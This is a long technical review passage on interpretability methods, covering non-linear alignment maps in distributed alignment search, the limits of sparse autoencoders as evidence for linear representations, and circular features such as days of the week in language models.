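The proof is easiest to follow for a network that computes a simple function such as "p and q". The four possible inputs are both false (1), only q true (2), only p true (3) and both true (4). The map sends each input's activation vector to a pair that repeats the input's number, so input 2 becomes (2, 2). The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable. If the base is input 2 and the source is input 1, replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 2).

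No real input has the code (1, 2), so nothing yet determines which activation vector it should correspond to. The code also identifies the source and base inputs, which determine the answer the algorithm predicts. The map can therefore send (1, 2) to any activation vector that makes the network give that answer.

At least two algorithms solve the task. One stores p and the other stores whether p equals q, and both answer "true" if the stored value and q are both true. But they give different answers for this swap. In input 1, p is false, so the first algorithm answers "false", but p equals q, so the second answers "true". A map that fits the first algorithm sends (1, 2) to a vector that produces "false", and a different map that fits the second sends it to a vector that produces "true". Both algorithms get an IIA of 100% on the same network, however the network stores p and whether or not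 it compares p with q.

The full proof has to keep the map invertible when there are infinitely many inputs, so each swapped code needs its own activation vector. There are always enough vectors because the inputs are countable, and therefore so are the swapped codes, while any vector that produces a given answer lies in a small region of uncountably many vectors that produce the same answer. An induction then extends the argument to several layers, using the spare neurons to preserve what later variables depend on.

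Building this map requires complete knowledge of the network and of the correct answer for every swap. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem therefore shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. It also covers only swaps that use values from real inputs, although these are the swaps researchers use in practice.

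### What reversible networks can learn

Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can learn such maps by repeating the equality experiment that Geiger and colleagues had used to introduce DAS, in which a small network decides whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the IIA for the equality relations again fell substantially by the third layer, but with a ten-layer RevNet it was nearly perfect at all three layers. The linear result suggests that the network computes the two relations early on and later merges them, a pattern that does not appear in the RevNet result.

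The RevNets also succeeded on an untrained network, which doesn't compute equality. At the first layer, the most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80% on new test inputs, so it hadn't simply memorised its training examples. The first layer of an untrained network still preserves most of the information about the four objects. A sufficiently powerful map can compare the objects itself and then find activation vectors that make the network give the right answer. As the network trained, simpler maps became sufficient.

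Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to decide whether

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆).

One algorithm computes the two bracketed conditions and checks whether either holds. Another computes whether x₃ = x₄ and whether at least one of the other two pairs matches, then checks that both are true. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to encode the first algorithm's variables in its second layer and another network to encode the second algorithm's variables there. With linear maps, the algorithm each network had learned scored almost perfectly at that layer, while the other algorithm scored only about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With RevNets, this difference almost disappeared in the first network and disappeared completely in the second. This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the results on untrained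 networks, because here the linear maps correctly identified the algorithm each network was using and the non-linear maps didn't.

### A variable that the RevNet couldn't find

In the equality task, the RevNet failed to find the identity of the first object, as DAS had, and IIA again stayed near 50%. The theorem implies that a perfect map should exist if the assumptions hold, so Sutter and colleagues looked into why the RevNet failed.

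The RevNet couldn't fit even its training data when it had the usual 1.28 million examples. Its IIA on them never exceeded 0.55, whereas with only 1,000 training examples it exceeded 0.99. So the RevNet could memorise a small set of swaps, but it probably wasn't powerful enough to represent a map that works for a large one.

The activations apparently still contained the information about the first object, since no two of 1.28 million random inputs had the same activation vector in any of the ten repetitions. But the network had moved inputs with the same equality relations closer together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between two such inputs was about 0.0003, about 45 times smaller than the smallest distance between inputs whose relations differed (0.015). In the raw inputs, the first distance was still about half the second. A map that recovers the first object has to magnify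 these tiny differences.

So a non-linear map of limited size doesn't find everything. It failed on a variable that the network didn't need to keep accessible, and a useful method should fail there. But the same map did well on untrained networks and on the wrong algorithm, so its success is still weak evidence of what the network computes.

### Language models that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the name task from the GPT-2 experiments. The algorithm's only variable records whether the names come in the order ABBA, as in "Mary, John, John, Mary", or ABAB. The answer is the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB. The swap covered half the dimensions of a middle layer.

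Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with a RevNet, IIA was near 100% for untrained models of every size, and the algorithm could also be aligned with the trained versions of the two smaller models, though less accurately. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. Their IIA can still be high because IIA measures only the output after a swap. If the base and source were the same input, the swap would change nothing, and an untrained model would still give its original answer. But when the inputs differ, the map can send the swapped code to a new activation vector and so produce an answer that the model would never have given without the swap.

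The training curves also suggest that the map itself was computing the solution. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's loss stayed roughly level from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. This looks more like a network learning to solve a problem than one gradually locating a variable that was already there.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer RevNet had a nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before the model's training started. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training progressed. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end.

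### Does this favour linear representations?

Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the model stores the variable linearly, since the linear map succeeds when the model succeeds and fails when it fails, but they say they can't justify this formally. They also point out that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the linear map too may have been learning part of the task.

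A simpler explanation for why linear maps are useful here is that they can do very little computation of their own, so they usually work only if the network has already done most of it. A one-layer RevNet is also limited, and it too did better as the model learned. Both results are expected if training makes the variable easier to extract, and neither shows that the final encoding is a flat subspace.

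For a researcher using DAS, this is still a strong argument for linear maps. A high IIA with a rotation rules out many more possibilities than the same IIA with an eight-layer RevNet. But this doesn't show that the network encodes information only linearly, because a search restricted to linear maps can't rule out non-linear encodings. Even a high IIA with a rotation needs careful interpretation, since Geiger and colleagues found that rotations can raise IIA in untrained networks too if the layers are very wide.

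In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. They also listed studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness, syntax and other subjects, all of which assumed that a linear transformation could identify the variable if it was present. The lack of known exceptions would be stronger evidence for linearity if more of these studies had used methods that could detect non-linear storage.

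### An old problem in philosophy

Philosophers faced an earlier version of this dilemma. Early theories held that a physical system implements a computation if its states can be matched to the computation's states so that the transitions correspond. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. For example, one could list the states that a rock passes through in an hour and label them, in order, as the steps of a chess program.

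A common reply, developed by David Chalmers among others, is that the system must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, and that changing one part must have the effects the computation predicts. The rock fails this test because nothing guarantees that altering one of its states would produce the right next state. Interchange interventions test this kind of claim, but the theorem shows that passing every such test can be trivial if there are no limits on how one divides the system into parts.

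On Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, therefore, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which class of maps is permitted. The network implements the algorithm if some map in that class re-expresses the network's variables so that each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to a separate group of them.

They illustrate the problem with a circuit for the equality task. Its first intermediate variable, D₁, records whether the first pair matches. Its second, D₂, already holds the final answer, which the circuit copies to its output. The circuit has no separate variable for whether the second pair matches, but one is easy to define, because the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. For instance, if the first pair matches and the second doesn't, D₁ is true and D₂ is false.

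With this redefinition, the circuit counts as implementing the natural algorithm, which compares each pair and then compares the results. In the natural algorithm, one can change the result for the first pair without changing the result for the second. Imitating this in the circuit takes a strange intervention, which overwrites D₁ and also rewires D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair and the new value. Geiger, Harding and Icard question whether such a circuit should count as implementing the algorithm, and they note that permitting more maps may also lead to too many claims about what a system represents.

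They answer that the choice of maps should depend on what we want from a computational explanation, and that these questions are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. By that standard, the map in the proof explains very little. Building it requires knowing in advance what the algorithm predicts for every swap, so we can't use it to learn anything new about how the network will behave.

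### New names and new objects

Sutter and colleagues ran one experiment that tests generalisation directly. In their main experiments on the name task, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training set. When they used entirely different names for training and testing, the RevNet no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the RevNet's IIA was still perfect and the linear map's was reasonably high.

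The difference may arise because the map has to do more in an untrained model. There, the later layers have not learned to produce the right name, so the map probably has to learn which activation vectors lead to each name, and this does not help with names absent from its training data. In a trained model, the later layers can already produce either name, so the map only has to change which one they output.

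This result is encouraging because it means a non-linear map can pass a test that the untrained model fails. But testing on new inputs isn't always enough, because it can detect a map that has memorised its examples but not one that has learned to solve the task itself. In the equality experiment, the objects were random vectors, so practically every object in the test set was new, and the RevNet still exceeded 80% on the untrained network. That task has only two possible answers, so the map could learn how to produce each of them and how to compare objects in general.

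The test also doesn't show how the trained Pythia model stores the order of the names. The RevNet did better than the linear map on new names. Part of the encoding may be non-linear, or the RevNet may have combined several linear features into one that the model doesn't use, as the MLP probes apparently did in Othello-GPT.

### Other ways to restrict the map

Researchers can also run the same kind of map on an untrained network and subtract its score, much as Hewitt and Liang subtracted a probe's accuracy on random tags. This would have shown that the RevNets' scores were misleading in both experiments, but not in the networks trained to use a known algorithm, because a trained network may contain information useful for many algorithms that it doesn't use. For those networks, a better control is to test whether a rival algorithm for the same task scores just as well.

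Limiting the map's complexity helps too, but there is no principled way to choose the limit. Suppose a linear map reaches an IIA of 90% and a two-layer RevNet reaches 98%. The extra 8 points could come from a non-linear encoding or from the RevNet's own computation. Plotting IIA against complexity shows how much a variable's IIA depends on the map's complexity, but not where to set the limit. The debate over probe complexity didn't settle how to choose a limit either.

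In the proof, the map sends swapped codes to vectors that no real input produces, so one might require the vectors a swap creates to resemble real activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds a term for this to the DAS objective, alongside the usual one for the output, and evaluates the maps on data outside their training set. Its maps are linear, however, and such a requirement wouldn't be enough to block the theorem. If a real input clearly produces the answer "true", so does every vector close enough to its activation vector. An unrestricted map could send all the swapped codes that need the answer "true" to such vectors, which would look almost exactly like real activations.

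Choosing a specific non-linear form in advance may be more promising. *Roots for Verbs* replaces the coordinate swap with a partial move from one state towards another along the shortest path in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits tree-like structures such as the grammar of a sentence. Such a map can express something that a rotation can't, but has much less freedom than a large RevNet. Researchers also learn more from a success if they chose the geometry because of a hypothesis about the feature. For example, a map that changes only the angle on a circle would test whether a model stores the days of the week as angles on that circle.

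### A non-linear gain that may be linear

The best results so far for non-linear variants of DAS on a shared benchmark come from a 2025 competition based on the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered two such methods. One passes the rotated features through a small MLP that ends in tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The other uses only the tanh. These are their IIAs for the language model Llama-3.1 8B, in percent, averaged over layers:

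| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With MLP and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language of a city | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Carried digit in addition | 54 | 53 | – |
| Position of the answer, synthetic questions | 77 | – | 81 |
| Letter of the answer, synthetic questions | 94 | – | 95 |

The first three rows come from RAVEL, which tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of a city from the others. The gains there are large, at 8 to 12 points. They are small for the multiple-choice questions, and there is no gain for the carried digit, although only the simpler method was tested on it.

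Arad and colleagues describe the MLP as part of the training procedure only. If so, the map that produced the test scores was still linear, and the 12 extra points for country came from finding a better subspace that ordinary DAS missed. The improvement would then not be evidence that Llama stores facts about cities non-linearly. It would fit Tanyel and Ayvaz's finding that the training objective has a large influence on which direction DAS learns.

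The description doesn't make clear whether the tanh in the simpler method also disappears after training, but it may not matter. If the tanh is undone exactly, applying it to each coordinate, swapping some coordinates and then undoing it gives the same result as swapping them without it, so the simpler method can perform only the swaps that a rotation can. Its scores on RAVEL were almost identical to those of the MLP version, which also suggests that the MLP's ability to mix features made little difference.

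Arad and colleagues attribute the gains to non-linearity but ask for more controls, because a powerful map could learn the variable itself. That risk is smaller if the MLP plays no part in the test, but then we also learn less from the results about how the model encodes cities. A direct test would keep an invertible non-linear map in place during evaluation and compare it with the improved rotation on cities not used to train either one, with an untrained copy of the model as a control.

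## Sparse autoencoders: what they recover and what they leave unexplained

Linear probes and distributed alignment search can only test for features that a researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from millions of activation vectors without researchers specifying the features in advance. Researchers then read the texts on which a direction is active to work out what it represents. If networks store nearly all their features as directions, this method could eventually produce the complete list of features that one proposal for checking AI systems requires.

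### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small neural network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a list f of strengths, one for each direction in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

Researchers call the entries of f latents. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent and adds up the results:

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The columns of W_d are the directions, and b_e and b_d are learned constants. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many directions as h has numbers. Training minimises the average of

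‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, and λ sets how much sparsity is worth compared with accuracy.

Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, with cat along (1, 0), happy along (0, 1) and French along (−1, −1), and the SAE has learned these directions. Its encoder weights are (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for happy and (−0.5, −0.5) for French, and all the constants are 0. A text with cat at strength 3 has the activation vector (3, 0), which gives weighted sums of 3, 0 and −1.5. The −1.5 is interference between cat and French, and ReLU removes it by setting it to 0. The latents are therefore (3, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 3(1, 0) = (3, 0). A text with French at strength 2 has the vector (−2, −2), which gives weighted sums of −2, −2 and 2. ReLU sets the two negative sums to 0, and the decoder returns 2(−1,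 −1) = (−2, −2), so the reconstruction is again exact.

The penalty is necessary because the same vector can be built in many ways. Cat at 3 gives (3, 0), but so does cat at 4 combined with happy at 1 and French at 1. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 for cat alone and 0.6 for the combination, so training favours cat alone. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate strengths. Lowering cat from 3 to 2.95 reduces the penalty by 0.005 and adds only 0.0025 to the reconstruction error.

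Newer designs reduce this shrinkage by controlling sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does the same across a batch of activation vectors. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

### Three assumptions

A sparse autoencoder's decoder relies on features adding up, its loss relies on few features being active at once, and its encoder relies on a single weighted sum with a threshold being enough to detect each one. Only the first of these assumptions is part of the linear representation hypothesis, so a network could store every feature as a direction and still violate the other two.

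The small SAE above shows how the encoder's assumption can fail. A text with cat at 1 and French at 2 has the vector (1, 0) + 2(−1, −1) = (−1, −2). The weighted sums are −1, −2 and 1.5, so the encoder outputs 1.5 for French and 0 for cat, although the network stores both features linearly. Each latent in a ReLU encoder is a single neuron, so the more demanding capacity bound of Garg and colleagues applies to it.

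A good reconstruction doesn't confirm the first assumption either, because an SAE can also approximate a curve by using several directions.

### Early successes

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and work by a team at Anthropic showed that the method worked on small language models. The latents included some for DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024, Anthropic applied SAEs to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge and described itself as the bridge.

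An SAE has too many latents for people to check by hand, so researchers usually automate the work. A language model reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description of the latent. A model then uses the description to predict which other texts, or which words in them, activate the latent. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score. These scores and reconstruction error became the standard evidence that SAEs find a network's real features.

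### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

If these scores measure what a network has learned, they should be low for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). As a control, they also gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

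In the largest model, the interpretability scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. Trained and random networks were also closer to each other in reconstruction quality than either was to the control. In the smallest models, the interpretability scores of trained and random networks differed more.

The random networks may have inherited linear structure from their input. If a word's vector is a sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, multiplying it by a random matrix M gives z₁(Ma₁) + z₂(Ma₂) + …, which has the same strengths z₁, z₂, … along new directions. Activation functions don't generally preserve such sums, but Heap and colleagues found that a small random network with ReLU can even make vectors easier to reconstruct from a few directions. They left open whether preserving the input's structure or adding to it matters more in transformers.

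The latents from trained and random networks differed in a way that the scores didn't measure. In random networks, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes them easy to describe. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore allow that SAEs may find something of interest in trained models. They also cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained networks than from random ones.

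This result removes some of the evidence for linearity, though it doesn't count against linearity itself. An interpretable latent may reflect how words enter the network rather than anything the network learned to represent as a direction.

### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained the encoder. Another fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained its thresholds and the dictionary. A third let the dictionary's directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above.

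These are some of the results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures. Probing accuracy is for a probe that uses only the single best latent, and chance is 0.5. The editing score comes from RAVEL, the test on attributes of cities. The first row is for a JumpReLU SAE and the others are for BatchTopK SAEs.

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions random | Encoder weights random |
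|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing score | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with nearly random directions. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

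This criticism is convincing for probing accuracy, because with more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The other results are less damaging, because the best-performing baseline is only partly random. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. When the directions or the encoder weights are completely random, reconstruction and editing are clearly worse, so these two measures detect some of what a trained SAE has learned.

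Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data for which they knew the true features. Each 100-dimensional activation vector combined about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance or slightly more but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, matched only three of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

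These failures count only against SAEs, because the artificial features are linear by construction. They also show that reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary is correct, because an SAE can rebuild most of a vector from directions that the network doesn't use.

### Are the latents useful?

If SAEs separate a network's concepts, probes that use SAE latents should need less data and cope better with noisy labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 binary classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes applied logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The alternatives, including logistic regression and MLPs, used the model's ordinary activations.

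For each task, the researchers selected the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on test data. SAE probes didn't help on average with scarce or unbalanced data either, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

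They also generalised worse to unfamiliar kinds of text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French. The latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all, so its description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

Some apparent advantages of SAEs came from weak baselines. When SAE probes could use every token in a text and ordinary probes could use only the last one, SAE probes did better 19.6% of the time. That share fell to 8.7% after Kantamneni and colleagues added an ordinary probe that also used every token. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single SAE latent did better than logistic regression on the mislabeled examples, but logistic regression could also reveal that the dataset had labeling errors.

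*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model towards them. It took 500 concepts for each task from the descriptions of SAE latents in two Gemma-2 models, and gave the supervised methods up to 144 training texts per concept, half with the concept and half without it. A language model judged the steered text on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Prompting steered best, followed by finetuning. The best methods for detection included difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation vector of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means at both tasks.

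Some of this gap may come from how researchers choose and label latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select and label latents. SAEs then steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of finetuning, on the same benchmark. The dictionaries evidently contained useful directions that could not be found from the original labels. But relying on labelled examples gives up some of the advantage of SAEs, which are supposed to work without labelled data.

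SAEs lost to methods that also assume linearity, so none of these results counts against linear representation. Logistic regression detects a concept along a single direction, and difference-in-means uses a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model. SAEs more likely lost because the dictionary lacked the best direction for a concept, split the concept among several latents, or had a misleading label. Evidence against linearity would have to be structure in the activations that sums of a few directions fail to capture, however large the dictionary becomes.

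### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

There does seem to be such a remainder. As SAEs grow, their reconstruction error falls towards a level above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by splitting it into parts:

1. Compute the error h − ĥ for a large number of activation vectors.
2. Find the linear map that best predicts the error from h.
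3. Call the predicted part linear error and the rest non-linear error.
4. Repeat this for SAEs of different sizes. The portion of the linear error that disappears as SAEs grow consists of features that were absent from the smaller dictionaries.

Features missing from an SAE produce error that is a linear function of the activation. Suppose three features lie along perpendicular axes and the SAE has no direction for the third. It reconstructs the activation (3, 0, 2) as (3, 0, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0, 2). A linear map that keeps only the activation's third coordinate predicts this error exactly.

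Across the SAEs they tested, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with about 16,000 latents, of which about 60 were active at a time, had roughly equal amounts of linear and non-linear error. The parts behaved differently in larger SAEs with about the same number of active latents:

| Part of the error | What happens as the SAE grows |
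|---|---|
| Absent features | Shrinks as the dictionary learns them |
| Remaining linear error | Stays, if the measured trend continues |
| Non-linear error | Stays roughly constant |

The non-linear error for each token also stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew, so larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. The error fell when more latents were active at once, and in some other layers it also fell slightly with SAE size. The estimate of how much linear error will remain is extrapolated from existing SAEs.

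When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the non-linear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved about as much as expected from the size of that part. The non-linear part therefore contains something that affects the output, and it matters more than random noise would.

### Non-linear error without non-linear features

The term "non-linear error" refers only to how the error depends on h. An SAE's mistakes can produce non-linear error even if every feature is linear, so the amount of this error doesn't measure how much a network stores non-linearly.

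For example, the small SAE with cat, happy and French makes no error on texts with one feature. But for a text with cat at 1 and French at 2, the activation vector is (−1, −2) and the reconstruction is (−1.5, −1.5), which leaves an error of (0.5, −0.5). A linear map that predicts zero error for every text with only the cat feature or only the happy feature must predict zero everywhere. The error is therefore a non-linear function of the activation vector, although all three features are stored as directions.

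A non-linear feature can also produce linear error. If an SAE completely missed a plane containing the circle of days, the error would be the part of h that lies in that plane. A linear map can extract this part, so the whole circle would count as linear error. The linear and non-linear parts of the error therefore don't correspond to linear and non-linear features.

Engels and colleagues suspect that most non-linear error comes from the SAE itself. To test this, they took vectors that an SAE had produced, which are sums of directions by construction, and ran them through the SAE again. They added random noise either to the SAE's input, to represent features it can't learn, or to its output, to represent its own mistakes. The estimated non-linear error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise and only 0.14 with the input noise. This supports their suspicion, but random noise may behave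 differently from a structured non-linear code.

Another experiment makes it less likely that the encoder alone causes the non-linear error. Engels and colleagues kept the same dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents for each vector. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the non-linear error almost unchanged. However, the search was not guaranteed to find the best latents. The remaining error could also come from slightly wrong directions in the dictionary, which no encoder can correct.

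They also trained new SAEs on the linear and non-linear parts of the error separately. The SAE trained on non-linear error left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. So non-linear error seems to contain fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn, but the difference is modest.

One test gave more support to the linear hypothesis. If a vector is a sum of perpendicular directions, each either absent or present at a fixed strength, a linear map can predict its squared length perfectly. Such a map predicted the squared length of the models' activation vectors almost perfectly, but predicted that of the non-linear error less well. We would expect this if most of the activation vector were linear, although the test can't establish the format of any particular feature.

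### New combinations of features

An SAE or a probe may also do well on familiar text but fail when familiar features appear in a new combination. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure in networks that store more features than they have dimensions.

Suppose that in the earlier example with three features, the training texts combine cat with happy and happy with French, but never cat with French. The first coordinate is positive whenever cat is present and negative whenever French is, so a probe based on its sign detects cat correctly in all of these texts. But in a new text with cat at 1 and French at 2, the first coordinate is −1, and the probe wrongly classifies cat as absent.

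No linear probe for cat could classify every combination correctly. A text with cat at 1 and happy at 4 has the vector (1, 4), and a text with cat at 1 and French at 4 has the vector (−3, −4). Their midpoint is (−1, 0), which is also the vector for a text with happy at 1, French at 1 and no cat. A linear probe's score at the midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends, so a probe that detects cat in the first two texts must also detect it in the third.

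The features are still recoverable. The only combination of at most two features with positive strengths that produces (−1, −2) is cat at 1 and French at 2. Finding it requires sparse inference, which means searching for a few nonzero strengths that reconstruct this particular vector. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the FISTA algorithm, which starts with every strength at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error, shrinking them slightly each time and setting the smallest to zero. This takes 100 to 300 steps per vector, whereas an SAE's encoder needs only one. But the search doesn't depend on which combinations were common in training, except insofar as they shaped the dictionary.

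The difference between linear and non-linear recovery could matter in real models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use capacity formulas from Garg and colleagues to calculate that, for a million features with 100 active at once, non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000. The calculation treats the unknown constants in the formulas as 1, so the figures are rough.

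In their main experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated artificial vectors using between 50 and 10,000 linear features, with 10 active at a time. The task was to tell whether the first feature's strength was above 0.5. This feature appeared only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data.

When FISTA had the true dictionary, it was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size. When it had to learn the dictionary from the data, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more features, it failed to learn a good dictionary and did worse than the probe. SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

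Some of the probe's errors probably occur because the first feature always appeared with certain others in training, so the probe could use those as clues. More varied training data could correct this if there are as many dimensions as features. If there are more features than dimensions, there may be no accurate linear probe, as in the example with cats. A probe's failure on new combinations of features is therefore not evidence that the network stores the feature non-linearly.

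Barin-Pacela and colleagues have given two explanations for why SAEs fail. In the conference proceedings abstract, they attributed the failure to the encoder and reported that sparse inference helped substantially even when it used an SAE's dictionary. In an updated version, they attribute the failure mainly to the dictionary, because replacing the encoder with FISTA didn't close the gap. With 5,000 features, the directions in the SAEs' dictionaries had cosine similarities of only about 0.2–0.35 with the true ones. If the later explanation is right, a better encoder won't be enough, which would fit what Engels and colleagues found when they replaced the encoder in Gemma. The features were linear by design, so the method is at fault in both explanations.

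In real language models, the differences have so far been small. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse inference with its own dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy, against 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for an SAE. But these tasks don't test new combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found no public benchmark that keeps known combinations out of its training texts, so it isn't yet clear how often this problem affects probes and SAEs in practice.

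## Features arranged on circles and curves

A sparse autoencoder treats each of its directions as a separate feature, even when several of them describe parts of the same feature. Engels and colleagues found the circle of days by using this tendency to search for features that need more than one dimension. Researchers have since found helices and more complicated curves in language models, and have worked out how models compute with some of them. They disagree about whether such shapes extend the linear representation hypothesis or contradict it.

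### Finding features that need a plane

If a network stores the days of the week on a circle, an SAE is likely to learn many directions in the plane of that circle, with neighbouring ones close together. It could instead reconstruct every day from directions along the two axes, but the sparsity penalty would be higher. Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), would need two active latents with a total strength of 1.40, whereas with its own direction it would need only one latent with a strength of 1.

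Engels and colleagues looked for such groups as follows:

1. Link any two dictionary directions whose cosine similarity is above a threshold, and treat each linked group as a cluster.
2. Reconstruct activation vectors using only the latents in one cluster.
3. Project the results onto pairs of principal components and test whether each cloud of points splits into one-dimensional features.

One test rotates the cloud to make its two coordinates as independent as possible. If the cloud combines two independent features, such as latitude and longitude, some rotation will separate them completely. The other test finds the straight line that passes close to the most points. If the cloud combines features that are never active together, many points will lie on one line, because an inactive feature contributes nothing. A circle cannot be split in either way, because its coordinates depend on each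 other at every rotation and no line passes close to most of its points.

In GPT-2 Small, the days ranked 9th out of 1,000 clusters on a combination of the two scores, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The language model Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they weren't sure why.

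The circles were usually clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity, which also set the circle's radius. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone, as the scaling property would predict.

### Adding days by rotation

If Monday is day 0, day k sits at an angle of 2πk/7 and has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

Adding m days means turning the vector through φ = 2πm/7, which takes (x, y) to

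(x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ).

For example, adding two days to Tuesday rotates (0.62, 0.78) by φ ≈ 103° to (−0.90, 0.43), which is Thursday. The same rotation takes Sunday to Tuesday, so the network needs no special rule for the end of the week.

For a fixed number of days, the rotation is a matrix multiplication, which a single set of weights can perform. But if the number of days comes from the text, cos φ and sin φ are activations, and the network has to multiply them by the day's coordinates. A weighted sum can't multiply two activations, so the computation is non-linear even though both inputs lie in flat subspaces.

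Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as by guessing, so a model can evidently have a circular representation without being able to do arithmetic with it.

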